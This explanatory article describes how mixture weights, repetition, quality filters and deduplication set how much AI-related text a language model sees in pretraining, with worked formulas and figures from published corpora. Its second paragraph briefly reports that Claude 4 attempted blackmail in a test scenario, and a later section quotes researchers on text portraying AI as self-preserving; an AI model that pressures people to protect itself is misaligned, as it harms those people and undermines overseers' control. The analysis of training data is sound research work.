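# How mixture weights, repetition, filtering and deduplication set how often a language model sees text about AI

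## From a share of the web to a share of training

A large language model learns to predict text, one small piece at a time, from a very large collection of documents called its training corpus. Most of a typical corpus comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, which publishes web pages for bulk download. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, put its holdings at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added every month. Developers discard most of these pages, remove duplicates, add code, papers and encyclopedias, and then decide how much of each source the model will see.

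A topic's share of the web is therefore a poor guide to its share of training. Here, AI text means any text about artificial intelligence, and AI narratives are the part of it that depicts how an AI system behaves, whether in fiction, news or argument. The amount of AI text in training matters because language models may form expectations about AI behaviour from it and then behave accordingly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of this hypothesis. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given it some indirect support by tracing the blackmail that Claude 4 attempted in a test scenario largely to gaps in safety training. Those gaps left the model to fall back on what it had absorbed in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model is trained on its corpus.

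### How developers build a corpus

Developers usually start with one or more dated snapshots of Common Crawl. Software extracts the main text from each page and drops the menus, adverts and footers. Developers then filter the pages with a blocklist of web addresses, a language classifier, crude rules about length and repetition, and often a trained classifier that scores pages for quality. Next, they search for copies and near-copies and keep one of each. They combine the remaining pages with other sources and give each source a mixture weight, which is the fraction of training tokens drawn from it. A token is a word or part of a word, about four characters of English. During training, a sampler picks documents according to those weights.

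*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes roughly this sequence for a commercial-scale model. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) does too, with a final step that upsamples (repeats) chosen text to "deliberately increase the exposure of verified, high-value data".

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers of this model family, whose data and recipe are public, started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules cut these to 38.8 billion, and three rounds of duplicate removal cut them to 9.7 billion. The team then gave each remaining document one of 24 topic labels and a quality score, and used both to decide what to sample. At most 3.15 billion web documents, or about one in eighty of the original set, contributed any text to the final pretraining mix.

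Some developers remove duplicates before they finish filtering. Duplicate removal takes a lot of computing, so developers typically leave it until last, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) point out in *FineWeb2*. They removed duplicates before filtering their own multilingual corpus because they wanted to try many filters and see the effect of each on the finished dataset. *CuraWeb* (2026) first removes exact copies, going from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies an extended blocklist of web addresses, which removes another 2.3 billion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) removes duplicates after filtering with simple rules and before filtering with a model. *QuRating* (2024) also recommends removing duplicates before choosing documents by quality.

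The order of filtering and deduplication doesn't affect which texts survive if the copies are exact and the filter judges each page on its own text. Pages that both steps would remove are counted under whichever step runs first, so removal rates from pipelines with different orders aren't comparable. With near-copies, the order can change which texts survive. If deduplication keeps a copy surrounded by junk, a later filter may remove it, and the text is lost even though a clean copy once existed. A filter that keeps a fixed top fraction of pages will also keep some copies in place of other texts unless deduplication runs first.

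Albalak and colleagues describe most of these steps in the same way. Each step that alters the dataset assigns every document a whole number, which is how many times the document goes into the final set. A page that fails a filter gets 0, a page that stays gets 1, and a page the developer wants to repeat gets 2 or more. How often a model sees text about AI depends on the combined effect of these numbers across all documents and steps.

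### The accounting

The raw share of text about AI is its fraction of the collected text before filtering, duplicate removal and weighting. Its training share is its fraction of all the tokens the model processes. Two properties of each source connect the raw share to the training share. The first is its number of unique tokens, which are the tokens left after filtering and duplicate removal, each counted once. The second is its number of epochs, or full passes over the source. This number can be fractional, so at 0.4 epochs the model sees 40% of a source, and at 3 epochs it sees all of it three times. Effective exposure is the number of training tokens of a given kind that the model processes, including repeats. For a single document, it is the expected number of times the model sees that document.

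Let T be the total number of training tokens. Source s has weight w_s (the weights add up to 1), U_s unique tokens, and AI share p_s, the fraction of its unique tokens that are AI text. The sampler draws w_s × T tokens from the source, so

epochs of source s = w_s × T / U_s

A fraction p_s of the tokens from each source is AI text. Adding up over the sources gives

AI tokens seen = T × Σ w_s p_s

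and Σ w_s p_s on its own is AI text's training share. The size of the source, U_s, has dropped out of the second formula. For a given weight, a smaller source means that the model sees the same passages more often, but it doesn't change the total amount of AI text.

A source's size limits how much weight it can get. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the work behind the Olmo 3 mixture, notes that most methods for choosing weights assume unlimited data, and so can propose mixes that repeat small sources far too often. If a developer allows at most k epochs, the first formula caps the weight w_s at k × U_s / T. The Olmo team avoided repeating any source more than about 4 to 7 times. Their Wikipedia and Wikibooks text came to 3.69 billion tokens in a run of 5.93 trillion, so even seven passes would have given it a weight of only 0.44%, and a source that small can add little AI text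 to training even if it is rich in it.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) set each source's weight in proportion to its size, so its share of training matched its share of the corpus. They trained for 400 billion tokens on a corpus of about 450 billion, and the formula gives 0.89 epochs for each of the four sources. Many developers don't set weights in proportion to size. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) deliberately departed from it for GPT-3.

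The Open-1B run's sampler picks a source at random, then takes the next document from a shuffled list of that source's documents. The chance of picking a source is proportional to its weight divided by its average document length, because the weight is a share of tokens and documents differ a lot in length. The run's mathematics and science source has a weight of 8% and documents of 6,743 tokens on average, against 1,252 for its main web source. If the sampler had ignored length and picked the mathematics and science source 8% of the time, that source would have supplied about 31% of the tokens. The software then joins the documents end to end and slices them into windows of 4,096 tokens, so a 100,000-token novel used once in training is split into about 25 separate pieces.

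These formulas can mislead in two ways. First, the number of unique tokens in a source depends on how someone searched for duplicates. No document in the Open-1B run comes up twice, but Donaghy and colleagues did not search for near-copies between their two web sources, so the same article can still come up from both sources.

The formulas also treat a source as uniform, which can mislead when a developer samples unevenly within it. Olmo 3's web text went from 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.51 trillion in the mix, an average of 0.55 epochs. But at most a third of the documents went in, because the team repeated high-quality pages and left out many others. In such cases, each piece of the source needs its own w, U and p. The Olmo team had already split theirs into 480 pieces by topic and quality.

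A different way to do the same sum is to follow AI text through the pipeline one step at a time. The exposure multiplier of a step is AI text's share after the step divided by its share before it, and

training share = raw share × the product of all the multipliers

For a step that removes text, the multiplier is the fraction of AI text that survives divided by the fraction of all text that survives. A filter that discards 99% of everything evenly therefore has a multiplier of 1. Penedo and colleagues report that about 40% of Common Crawl documents counted as English under the rule used for FineWeb, an earlier corpus. If we suppose that 60% of AI text is in English, which is an invented figure, and ignore differences in document length, this language filter multiplies AI text's share by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, before any quality filtering.

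Weighting also gives each whole source a multiplier, which is its weight divided by its share of the unique tokens. Olmo 3's code was 1.5% of the pool and 6.9% of the mix, a multiplier of about 4.7, while web text went from 87% to 76%, a multiplier of about 0.87. Because the steps multiply, errors compound, so someone who is unsure of three multipliers by a factor of two each can be wrong about the training share by a factor of eight.

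### One corpus, two AI shares

A hypothetical corpus has two sources. The web source holds 980 billion unique tokens, of which 0.5% are text about AI. The encyclopedia holds 20 billion, of which 2% are text about AI. The developer trains for 500 billion tokens and considers two sets of weights, one in proportion to the sources' sizes and one that raises the encyclopedia to a fifth of the mix.

| | Weights in proportion to size | Encyclopedia upsampled |
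|---|---|---|
| Weight of web / encyclopedia | 98% / 2% | 80% / 20% |
| Epochs of web / encyclopedia | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.41 / 5 |
| AI tokens from web | 2.45 billion | 2.0 billion |
| AI tokens from encyclopedia | 0.2 billion | 2.0 billion |
| AI tokens seen | 2.65 billion | 4.0 billion |
| Training share of AI text | 0.53% | 0.80% |

Upsampling the encyclopedia raises AI text's share of training by half without changing the corpus, but it reduces the variety. With proportional weights, the model sees no text twice, so its 2.65 billion AI tokens are all different. With the encyclopedia upsampled, it sees 2.0 billion different AI tokens from the web and the encyclopedia's 0.4 billion five times over, for a total of 2.4 billion different AI tokens. An encyclopedia article on AI goes from an even chance of appearing once to appearing five times.

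The result holds only if the encyclopedia has a higher share of text about AI than the web does. If only 0.1% of the encyclopedia were about AI, the same change of weights would lower the training share from 0.49% to 0.42%.

Changing the mixture weights can also change the share of AI text without changing the share of AI narratives. Suppose a fifth of the web's AI text is narrative, but only a twentieth of the encyclopedia's, which is mostly technical and historical. Narratives then make up 0.1% of both sources, so they make up 0.1% of the mixture whatever the weights. A developer who upsamples the encyclopedia gives the model 50% more AI text but no more AI narrative.

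### Existing, seen and learned

People often confuse how much text about AI exists, how much of it a model sees, and how much the model learns from it. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as attributing Claude's misbehaviour in tests to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This is a claim about what Claude learned. Counting such pages on the internet wouldn't establish it, nor would counting how often Claude saw them, though the claim would be hard to believe if Claude had hardly ever seen them.

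Measuring how much text about AI exists on the web requires sampling a crawl and classifying the pages, but the share found there can differ greatly from the share in training data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the sizes of two public datasets that researchers often use. DCLM-Pool has 240 trillion raw tokens, and DCLM-Baseline, a filtered set, has 5 trillion, or about 2% as many. The AI share of the pool is little guide to the AI share of the filtered set until someone also measures whether filtering keeps more or less than 2% of the AI text.

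Anyone who knows the mixture weight, size and AI share of each source can use the formulas above to calculate how much text about AI a model sees. Developers of closed models mostly don't publish those figures, so outsiders can only estimate the amount for such models.

Finding out what a model learns from a text takes an experiment, because equal exposure can have unequal effects. Tice and colleagues found that equal amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI shifted their models to very different degrees. The effect of the same exposure can also depend on the model's design. According to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, overfit more to repeated data, meaning that they fit the particular passages too closely and do worse on new text.

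## How quality filters change the amount of text about AI

A quality filter is a rule or a classifier (a small model that sorts documents into classes) used to decide which documents stay in a corpus. Developers now mostly choose filters by training small language models on the filtered text and comparing their test scores. The four filters below check things like punctuation, vocabulary and resemblance to chosen examples, not whether a page is about AI. A news report about a chatbot and a short story about a robot differ in all of these, so a filter can change how much of each the model is trained on without anyone intending it. Some researchers have since used a blocklist to remove AI text on purpose.

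### Rules and word lists

C4 is an early web corpus built from a single 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, and its filtering rules still appear in newer pipelines. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes these rules. The software keeps a line only if it ends in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and it drops short lines and lines that mention JavaScript or a cookie policy. It drops a whole page if the page is too short, isn't in English, or contains a curly bracket, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or any word from a list of "bad words". Each page either passes or fails, because the rules use no score or positive examples.

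When they built the FineWeb corpus, Penedo and colleagues tested most of these rules on the same snapshot. The punctuation rule removed around 30% of the tokens, and the other rules they tested removed about 7% together. They decided that 30% was too much and adopted only the others. They also added three rules of their own, which drop pages where

- at most 12% of the lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of the characters are in duplicated lines, or
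- at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters.

These three removed about 22% of the tokens.

Ordinary prose about AI, whether journalism or fiction, should pass most of these rules. The curly-bracket rule probably removes many machine learning tutorials, because code often contains curly brackets. The short-line rule probably removes some poems and pasted chatbot conversations. These are guesses based on how the rules work, since Penedo and colleagues didn't break down the removed text by subject.

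The word list is more likely to remove long texts than short ones, because one listed word anywhere removes the whole page. Suppose that listed words occur independently of each other, at an average rate of one per 10,000 words in every text. A 500-word news item about a chatbot then has a 95% chance of being kept, while a 10,000-word story about a robot has a 37% chance.

A word list also flags text regardless of context. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested C4's list and three other filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two student annotators judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, although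 the sample deliberately included many cases where the automated systems disagreed. The paper also cites a 2021 audit by Dodge and colleagues, which found that such lists remove harmless writing by queer people and sex educators.

Filters can also disagree about the same text. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the audited sentences that mention Central Americans, while a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities flagged 0.4% of them. A topic therefore has a separate keep rate (the fraction that survives) for each filter, and an audit of one filter is a poor guide to another. The audit didn't cover AI text, but filters may well disagree about stories of romance with an AI companion too.

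### Resemblance to reference text

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to tell good text from ordinary web text. Their positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books from the web, and WebText, which consists of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. Their negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The classifier used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to turn the words on a page into a score between 0 and 1.

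Brown and colleagues didn't set a fixed cut-off. For each page, the software draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly gives small numbers and occasionally a large one, and keeps the page if the number is greater than 1 minus the score. The distribution has a parameter α, which they set to 9. In the version that their code calls, the chance of drawing a number above x is (1 + x)^−α, so

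chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^−9

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" uses a filter that always keeps a page with a score of 1. A page that scores 0.9 has a 42% chance of staying, one that scores 0.5 has a 2.6% chance, and one that scores 0 has about a 0.2% chance. These figures use α = 9, which was chosen to match the spread of scores that the classifier gave to WebText and to keep some pages unlike the reference text. A lower α would be more lenient. With α = 3, a page that scores 0.5 would have a 30% chance. Filtering reduced the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of its original size.

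The random draw makes low-scoring AI text rare but doesn't eliminate it. If 10,000 amateur stories about AI each score 0.2, about 50 survive, whereas a fixed cut-off at 0.5 would leave none. Under the formula, a topic's average score is also a poor guide to how much of its text survives. If half of all AI articles score 1 and half score 0, the average is 0.5 and about 50% survive, but if every article scored 0.5, only 2.6% would.

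The examples of good text used to train a quality filter can favour some writers over others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Gururangan and colleagues, which found that filters trained on Wikipedia and an open copy of WebText tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. If the same is true of text about AI, a filter like GPT-3's would keep more of what journalists and academics write and less of what hobbyists write.

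### Resemblance to answers and explanations

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tried a different set of positive examples in *DataComp-LM*. DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a public testbed in which researchers filter the same pool of web text and train models on the results with a fixed recipe. The team trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive, to score pages by their words and word pairs. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negative examples were random web pages that had already passed simple filtering rules.

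The filter keeps the 10% of documents with the highest scores, without any random selection. A model trained on these documents scored 41.0 on a set of 22 tests, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect. When the filter was trained on positive examples like GPT-3's, with the same 10% cutoff, the score was 37.5. With the original examples, keeping 15% of documents lowered the score from 41.0 to 39.8, and keeping 20% lowered it to 38.7. All the processing steps together reduced the pool from 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6% of its original size.

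*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the positive examples used to train the DCLM classifier are mostly conversations with GPT-4, so the classifier may give high scores to pages that read like a chatbot's answers. DCLM's pool contains only pages from before 2023, so it includes very little of ChatGPT's output. On newer crawls, the same classifier could raise the share of pasted chatbot conversations, though this is speculation and would need testing.

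### Educational value

The fourth filter scores pages on how useful they are for teaching. Penedo and colleagues prompted Meta's Llama 3 model to grade 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5, adding a point for each criterion a page met. A page gets the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, and the second for more of it, even if shallow or disorganised. It gets the third if it is coherent and introduces key concepts from school curricula. The fourth and fifth are for pages that resemble a good textbook chapter for schoolchildren.

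Running Llama 3 on all of FineWeb would have been very expensive, so the team trained a much smaller model to predict the grades Llama 3 would give. They kept every page with a predicted grade of at least 3, a threshold they chose because it gave the best balance between results on knowledge tests and on other tests. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, or 8.7% of FineWeb's 15 trillion.

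An article that explains how a neural network learns could easily get three points. A story about a robot that turns on its makers would probably get only one or two, however good it is, because it doesn't introduce a concept from the school curriculum.

The filter's effect on research papers about AI is less clear. The team told Llama 3 to focus on school-level knowledge because they didn't want it to favour highly technical pages. But a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted research papers much better than one trained on FineWeb, with a perplexity of 23.4 against 32.3 (lower is better). The FineWeb-Edu model was worse on Reddit posts, at 29.9 against 23.8, and slightly worse on Wikipedia's computing articles, at 16.1 against 15.6, even though it did better on one broad set of technology articles. So although the filter favours technology text, it may not favour text about AI.

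### From keep rates to shares

A filter's exposure multiplier is the ratio of two keep rates, the topic's own and the one for all tokens:

share after = share before × (topic's keep rate / overall keep rate)

In the example below, a filter keeps 10% of a corpus overall. The shares and keep rates are all assumed.

| Kind of text | Share before | Keep rate | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
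| Explanatory articles on AI | 0.20% | 30% | 3.0 | 0.60% |
| Amateur fiction about AI | 0.10% | 4% | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| Other AI text | 0.20% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.20% |
| All AI text | 0.50% | 16.8% | 1.68 | 0.84% |

The filter discards 70% of the explanatory articles but 90% of all text, so the articles' share of the corpus triples. The share of AI text as a whole rises by two-thirds, and amateur fiction falls from a fifth of all AI text to about a twentieth.

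The same multipliers apply to how often the model sees a document, as long as the length of training stays the same. Suppose the corpus has 1 trillion tokens and the developer trains for 100 billion tokens. Without the filter, training covers a tenth of the corpus, so the model has a 10% chance of seeing each amateur story. With the filter, training covers all the remaining text once, but each story has only a 4% chance of surviving the filter. The expected number of times the model sees a story falls from 0.1 to 0.04, which is a multiplier of 0.4.

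A filter can multiply a topic's share of the text by at most 1 divided by the fraction of all text it keeps, because it can't keep more than 100% of the topic's text. A filter that keeps 10% of all text can raise a topic's share at most tenfold, and one that keeps half can at most double it. Stricter filters can therefore change the mix more. Developers can also change it more if they repeat high-scoring documents as well as cutting low-scoring ones.

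When two filters run in sequence, the second filter's keep rate must be measured on text that passed the first. If each filter alone keeps 20% of fiction about AI, the share that survives both could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. It would be 4% if the filters were independent and 20% if they kept exactly the same stories.

### Measured changes in topic and genre

Wettig and colleagues measured how the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers change the mix of topics and formats. They started with 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl that had already been filtered with simple rules and deduplicated. They labelled each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, using small models trained to copy the labels of a much larger one. Then they used each classifier separately to select the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the corpus, and compared the share of each topic and format.

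| Category | Share before | After FineWeb-Edu classifier | After DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology (topic) | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Entertainment (topic) | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
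| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Both classifiers keep 15% of text overall, but the FineWeb-Edu classifier keeps about 10% of creative writing, while DCLM's keeps about 43%. These two rates are calculated by multiplying the change in creative writing's share by the overall keep rate. Entertainment shrinks to a fifth of its original share under the FineWeb-Edu classifier and grows slightly under DCLM's.

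None of these categories is specific to AI, and text about AI is spread over many of them. Under the labelling rules, an explanation of how language models work would probably count as science and technology, a report on AI legislation as politics, and a review of a film about killer robots as entertainment. A science fiction story's topic label depends on its subject, and its format label is creative writing.

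The multiplier for knowledge articles on AI has to be found by counting those pages directly. Multiplying the separate figures for topic and format doesn't work, because they partly measure the same preference. Under the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the product would be 3.8 × 4.2, or about 16. With an overall keep rate of 15%, that would mean an impossible 240% of those articles survived.

The study probably understates how much filters change the mix in practice, since the finished DCLM and FineWeb-Edu datasets use stricter cut-offs than 15%. Wettig and colleagues also didn't compare topics before and after the first and largest cut, when simple rules and duplicate removal reduced the corpus from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion.

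### Do filters remove AI narratives?

Quality filters might remove many AI narratives, since many are in amateur fiction, forum threads and sensational news stories. We can test this roughly using the measured genre shares, if we assume that a filter treats text about AI like other text in the same genre.

In the worked example, the corpus had twice as much explanatory text on AI as amateur fiction about AI. If the explanatory articles count as knowledge articles and the stories as creative writing, the FineWeb-Edu classifier raises that ratio to 12 to 1. The DCLM classifier lowers it to about 1.3 to 1 and nearly triples the share of the corpus that is fiction about AI.

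AI narratives also appear in news, forum discussions and essays, such as an essay arguing that a superintelligent AI would deceive its makers. Both classifiers increase the share of essays and reduce the share of news. As a made-up example, suppose AI narratives are split equally between fiction, essays, news and forums. The four multipliers average about 1.0 for the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 1.6 for DCLM's. The FineWeb-Edu classifier would then leave the total share of AI narratives roughly unchanged, but double the share of essays and roughly halve the share of forum threads. DCLM's would raise the total by about 60%.

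The claim is wrong about quality filters in general, because they select text by style and source, and AI narratives vary in both. It is probably right about fiction under a filter for educational value.

This test is weakest for the DCLM classifier. Wettig and colleagues also trained models on random pages, mixed to match the topics and formats that each classifier had selected. This reproduced 84% of the average improvement in test scores from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, but only 35% of the improvement from DCLM's. The DCLM classifier therefore does much of its selecting within categories. The creative writing category includes poems, song lyrics, chapters of novels and short stories, and the classifier could keep AI fiction at a much higher or lower rate than the category as a whole.

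### Measuring the keep rate of AI text

None of the studies above measured keep rates for text about AI or science fiction, but doing so is fairly simple for a public filter. A researcher takes a random sample of the pages that enter the filter, labels each page by whether it is about AI and whether it is narrative, and runs the filter. The keep rate for AI narratives is the fraction of their tokens that survive, and dividing it by the keep rate for the whole sample gives the multiplier. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) compares broad topics before and after filtering in Romanian and English web text. Wettig and colleagues have published their labelled corpus, so someone could add a label for AI.

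The main difficulty is that AI text is rare. With the shares from the worked example, and treating pages as equally long, a random sample of 100,000 pages would contain about 200 explanatory articles on AI and 100 amateur stories about it. If 60 of the articles survive, the keep rate is 30%, give or take 6 percentage points. If 4 of the stories survive, the true rate could be from about 1% to 10%. If the filter keeps 10% of all pages, that sample couldn't show whether it cuts the share of AI fiction by 90% or leaves it unchanged. A researcher would need millions of pages and a keyword search to find likely candidates to label.

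Labelling errors also matter more for a rare topic. Suppose 0.5% of pages are about AI, and the labeller finds all of them but also mislabels 0.5% of the other pages as AI text. About half of the pages labelled as AI text would then be about something else. If the filter triples AI text's share, the measured multiplier would be only about 2, because the mislabelled pages pass the filter at roughly the same rate as other non-AI pages. A researcher could estimate the error by checking a few hundred of the labelled pages by hand, and then correct for it.

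## How duplicate removal changes the count of copies

The same text often appears at many web addresses. News sites run the same agency story, some sites mirror others, and Common Crawl downloads many pages again for later snapshots. Developers remove most of these copies because repeats take up computing time and make a model more likely to reproduce its training text word for word. For text about AI, this mainly changes how often each piece appears. Removing duplicates may reduce a news report that ran on forty sites to one copy in the corpus, while keeping all forty accounts that different people wrote of the same event.

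The number of copies left after deduplication depends on how similar two texts must be to count as copies and on how much of the corpus the software searches at once. Published corpora differ in both, and the second can matter far more.

### Repeated passages

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, describe two methods that many later projects have reused. One of them, exact substring matching, finds long passages that appear word for word in more than one document. Comparing every pair of documents isn't feasible, since C4 has about 365 million documents, which form more than 60 quadrillion pairs.

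Instead, the software joins all the documents into one long sequence and lists every suffix of it, meaning the text from some point to the end. It then sorts the list alphabetically to make a suffix array, in which suffixes with the same opening words are next to each other. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both start with "ana", so "ana" must occur twice. The software can find every repeated passage just by comparing neighbours.

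A passage counts as a duplicate if two documents share it and it is at least 50 tokens long, or roughly 35 to 40 words. Matches of under 10 tokens are common in ordinary text. Lee and colleagues read through matches of 25 tokens, found none that were falsely identified as duplicates, and doubled that length to be safe. The software deletes the passage from one document and keeps the rest of both.

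This can separate a famous text from the discussion of it. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which many pages about AI quote in full, come to about 60 words. If a thousand pages quote all three with the same wording and layout, the method could keep the laws on one page and delete them from the other 999, leaving only the commentary on those pages. A page that quotes only the first law would keep it, because one law is too short to match. Lee and colleagues mention a similar risk with attributions, which often repeat across documents, so deleting them could leave a model with the content but not its source.

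### Near-copies of whole documents

Exact matching can't tell that two documents are the same apart from small changes scattered through them. MinHash, a method from 1997, compares whole documents instead. The software first turns each document into a set of 5-grams, which are all its runs of five consecutive words. The overlap between two sets is their Jaccard similarity:

similarity = number of 5-grams in both documents / number of 5-grams in either document

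A 400-word news story has 396 5-grams, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. If an editor changes nine words that are far apart, the two versions share 351 5-grams and each has 45 of its own, so their similarity is 351 / 441, or just under 0.8. Changing 14 such words, or 3.5% of the story, lowers it to about 0.7. Cutting the story to its first 280 words also gives about 0.7.

Calculating the similarity of every pair would again take too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function gives each 5-gram a random-looking number that never changes, and the software records the smallest number for each document. The smallest number across the two documents is equally likely to come from any of their 5-grams, so the chance that both documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity, s.

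The software repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into r buckets of b numbers each. Two documents match if all b numbers agree in at least one bucket. All the numbers in a given bucket agree with a chance of s^b, so

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

Lee and colleagues used 450 buckets of 20 numbers. Two documents with a similarity of 0.7 agree on all 20 numbers in a given bucket with probability 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, so the chance that they match in at least one bucket is 1 − 0.9992^450, or about 30%. FineWeb uses 14 buckets of 8 numbers. The probability for a given bucket is then 0.7^8, or about 0.058, and the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.942^14, or about 56%.

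| Similarity | Lee and colleagues (b = 20, r = 450) | FineWeb (b = 8, r = 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 92% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The two methods differ more in practice than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues treated a match only as a candidate. They then calculated the pair's true similarity and its edit similarity, which measures how few words must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one document into the other. Both had to be above 0.8, so a pair with a similarity of 0.7 would always fail. FineWeb's software treats every match as a duplicate. An agency story with 14 scattered changes is therefore a separate text under Lee and colleagues' settings, but more likely than not a copy under FineWeb's. Penedo and colleagues accepted the less sharp cut-off to save computing, since their settings need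 112 hash functions instead of 9,000.

Both pipelines then join matches into clusters. If A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one cluster even when A and B don't match each other. FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster. Clustering makes widely published stories much easier to catch. Suppose ten sites run versions of a story, and every pair of versions has a similarity of 0.7. If there were only two versions, both would often survive in FineWeb. With ten, a given version has only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of matching none of the other nine, if we treat the matches as independent, so FineWeb almost always keeps just one of the ten.

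### How much more news repeats than other web text

In 2021, Lee and colleagues applied both methods to C4 and to RealNews, a collection of about 31 million news articles. Near-duplicates made up 3.04% of the documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews. Repeated passages of at least 50 tokens made up 7.18% of C4's tokens and 19.4% of RealNews's.

Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 looked computer-generated, such as flight adverts that differ only in cities and dates. In RealNews, many near-duplicates were the same article on several sites. One Reuters report on motorcycles in Southeast Asia appears both with and without a photo caption at the start. RealNews had already been filtered to remove articles with the same first 100 characters as another, but a caption at the start changes those characters, so the filter misses the copy.

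The near-duplicate rates give an exposure multiplier for news relative to general web text:

(1 − 0.1363) / (1 − 0.0304) = 0.89

The rates for repeated passages give 0.87. The paper also lists each dataset's size before and after removal. For near-duplicates, these sizes give a weaker effect, 0.93 by tokens and 0.95 by documents. Removing near-duplicates therefore cut the share of news by between 5% and 11% relative to general web text. If all the AI text in a corpus were news and everything else were like C4, AI text would fall from 0.50% of the corpus to about 0.45%.

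This change is small compared with those from quality filters, but it probably understates how much news repeats. Both datasets had already been through duplicate removal that took less compute. C4 also comes from a single snapshot, so its figures leave out the largest source of copies, Common Crawl's repeated visits to the same pages.

### The same page in many snapshots

Penedo and colleagues had about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots after their first filters. Removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots left 4 trillion tokens, while removing them within each snapshot separately, with the same MinHash settings, left 20 trillion.

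A search inside each snapshot can't find a copy in another snapshot. A page that Common Crawl downloaded for all 96 can therefore survive 96 times, while a search across snapshots leaves it once. The wider search also shrinks the corpus from 20 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, which raises the share of anything that remains by a factor of five. For a page with one copy in each of k snapshots, going from the narrow search to the wide one changes its share by

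5 / k

After duplicate removal, a page in one snapshot gets five times its former share, a page in five snapshots keeps its share, and a page in all 96 falls to about a twentieth of its former share.

The same figures give the number of times a model sees each page. A developer who trains on 1 trillion tokens from the 20-trillion-token version uses 5% of it, so the model sees a page that appears in all 96 snapshots 4.8 times on average, and a page that appears in only one 0.05 times. With the 4-trillion-token version, it sees either page 0.25 times on average. Changing the scope of the duplicate search changes the ratio between the two pages' counts by a factor of 96, compared with a factor of at most about 1.15 between news and general web text in the 2021 figures.

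An essay about AI risk that stayed online from 2013 to 2023 could appear in many snapshots, while a news item that its publisher soon took down would appear in few. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot, so it can keep a copy of the essay from every snapshot that contains it, which gives the essay much more weight than the news item.

Penedo and colleagues chose the narrower search because it produced better models. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each version. The model trained on the wide-search version did only slightly better than one trained on data with no duplicates removed. The model trained on the narrow-search version matched one trained on RefinedWeb, a strong earlier corpus.

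To find out why, Penedo and colleagues looked at an old snapshot, 2013-48. The wide search had started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, so it had compared this one with almost everything newer. It kept about 31 billion of the snapshot's tokens and removed about 460 billion. They then deleted the duplicates within the removed text, which left 171 billion tokens. A model trained on this deduplicated text did better than one trained on the kept text, which had more adverts, meaningless lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

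A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online. Common Crawl collects them again later, so duplicate removal deletes their 2013 copies and leaves mostly 2013 text that soon disappeared from the web. The good pages are still in the corpus as later copies, but each now has no more weight than a page of spam. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of duplicate removal comes from shrinking clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that shrinking clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

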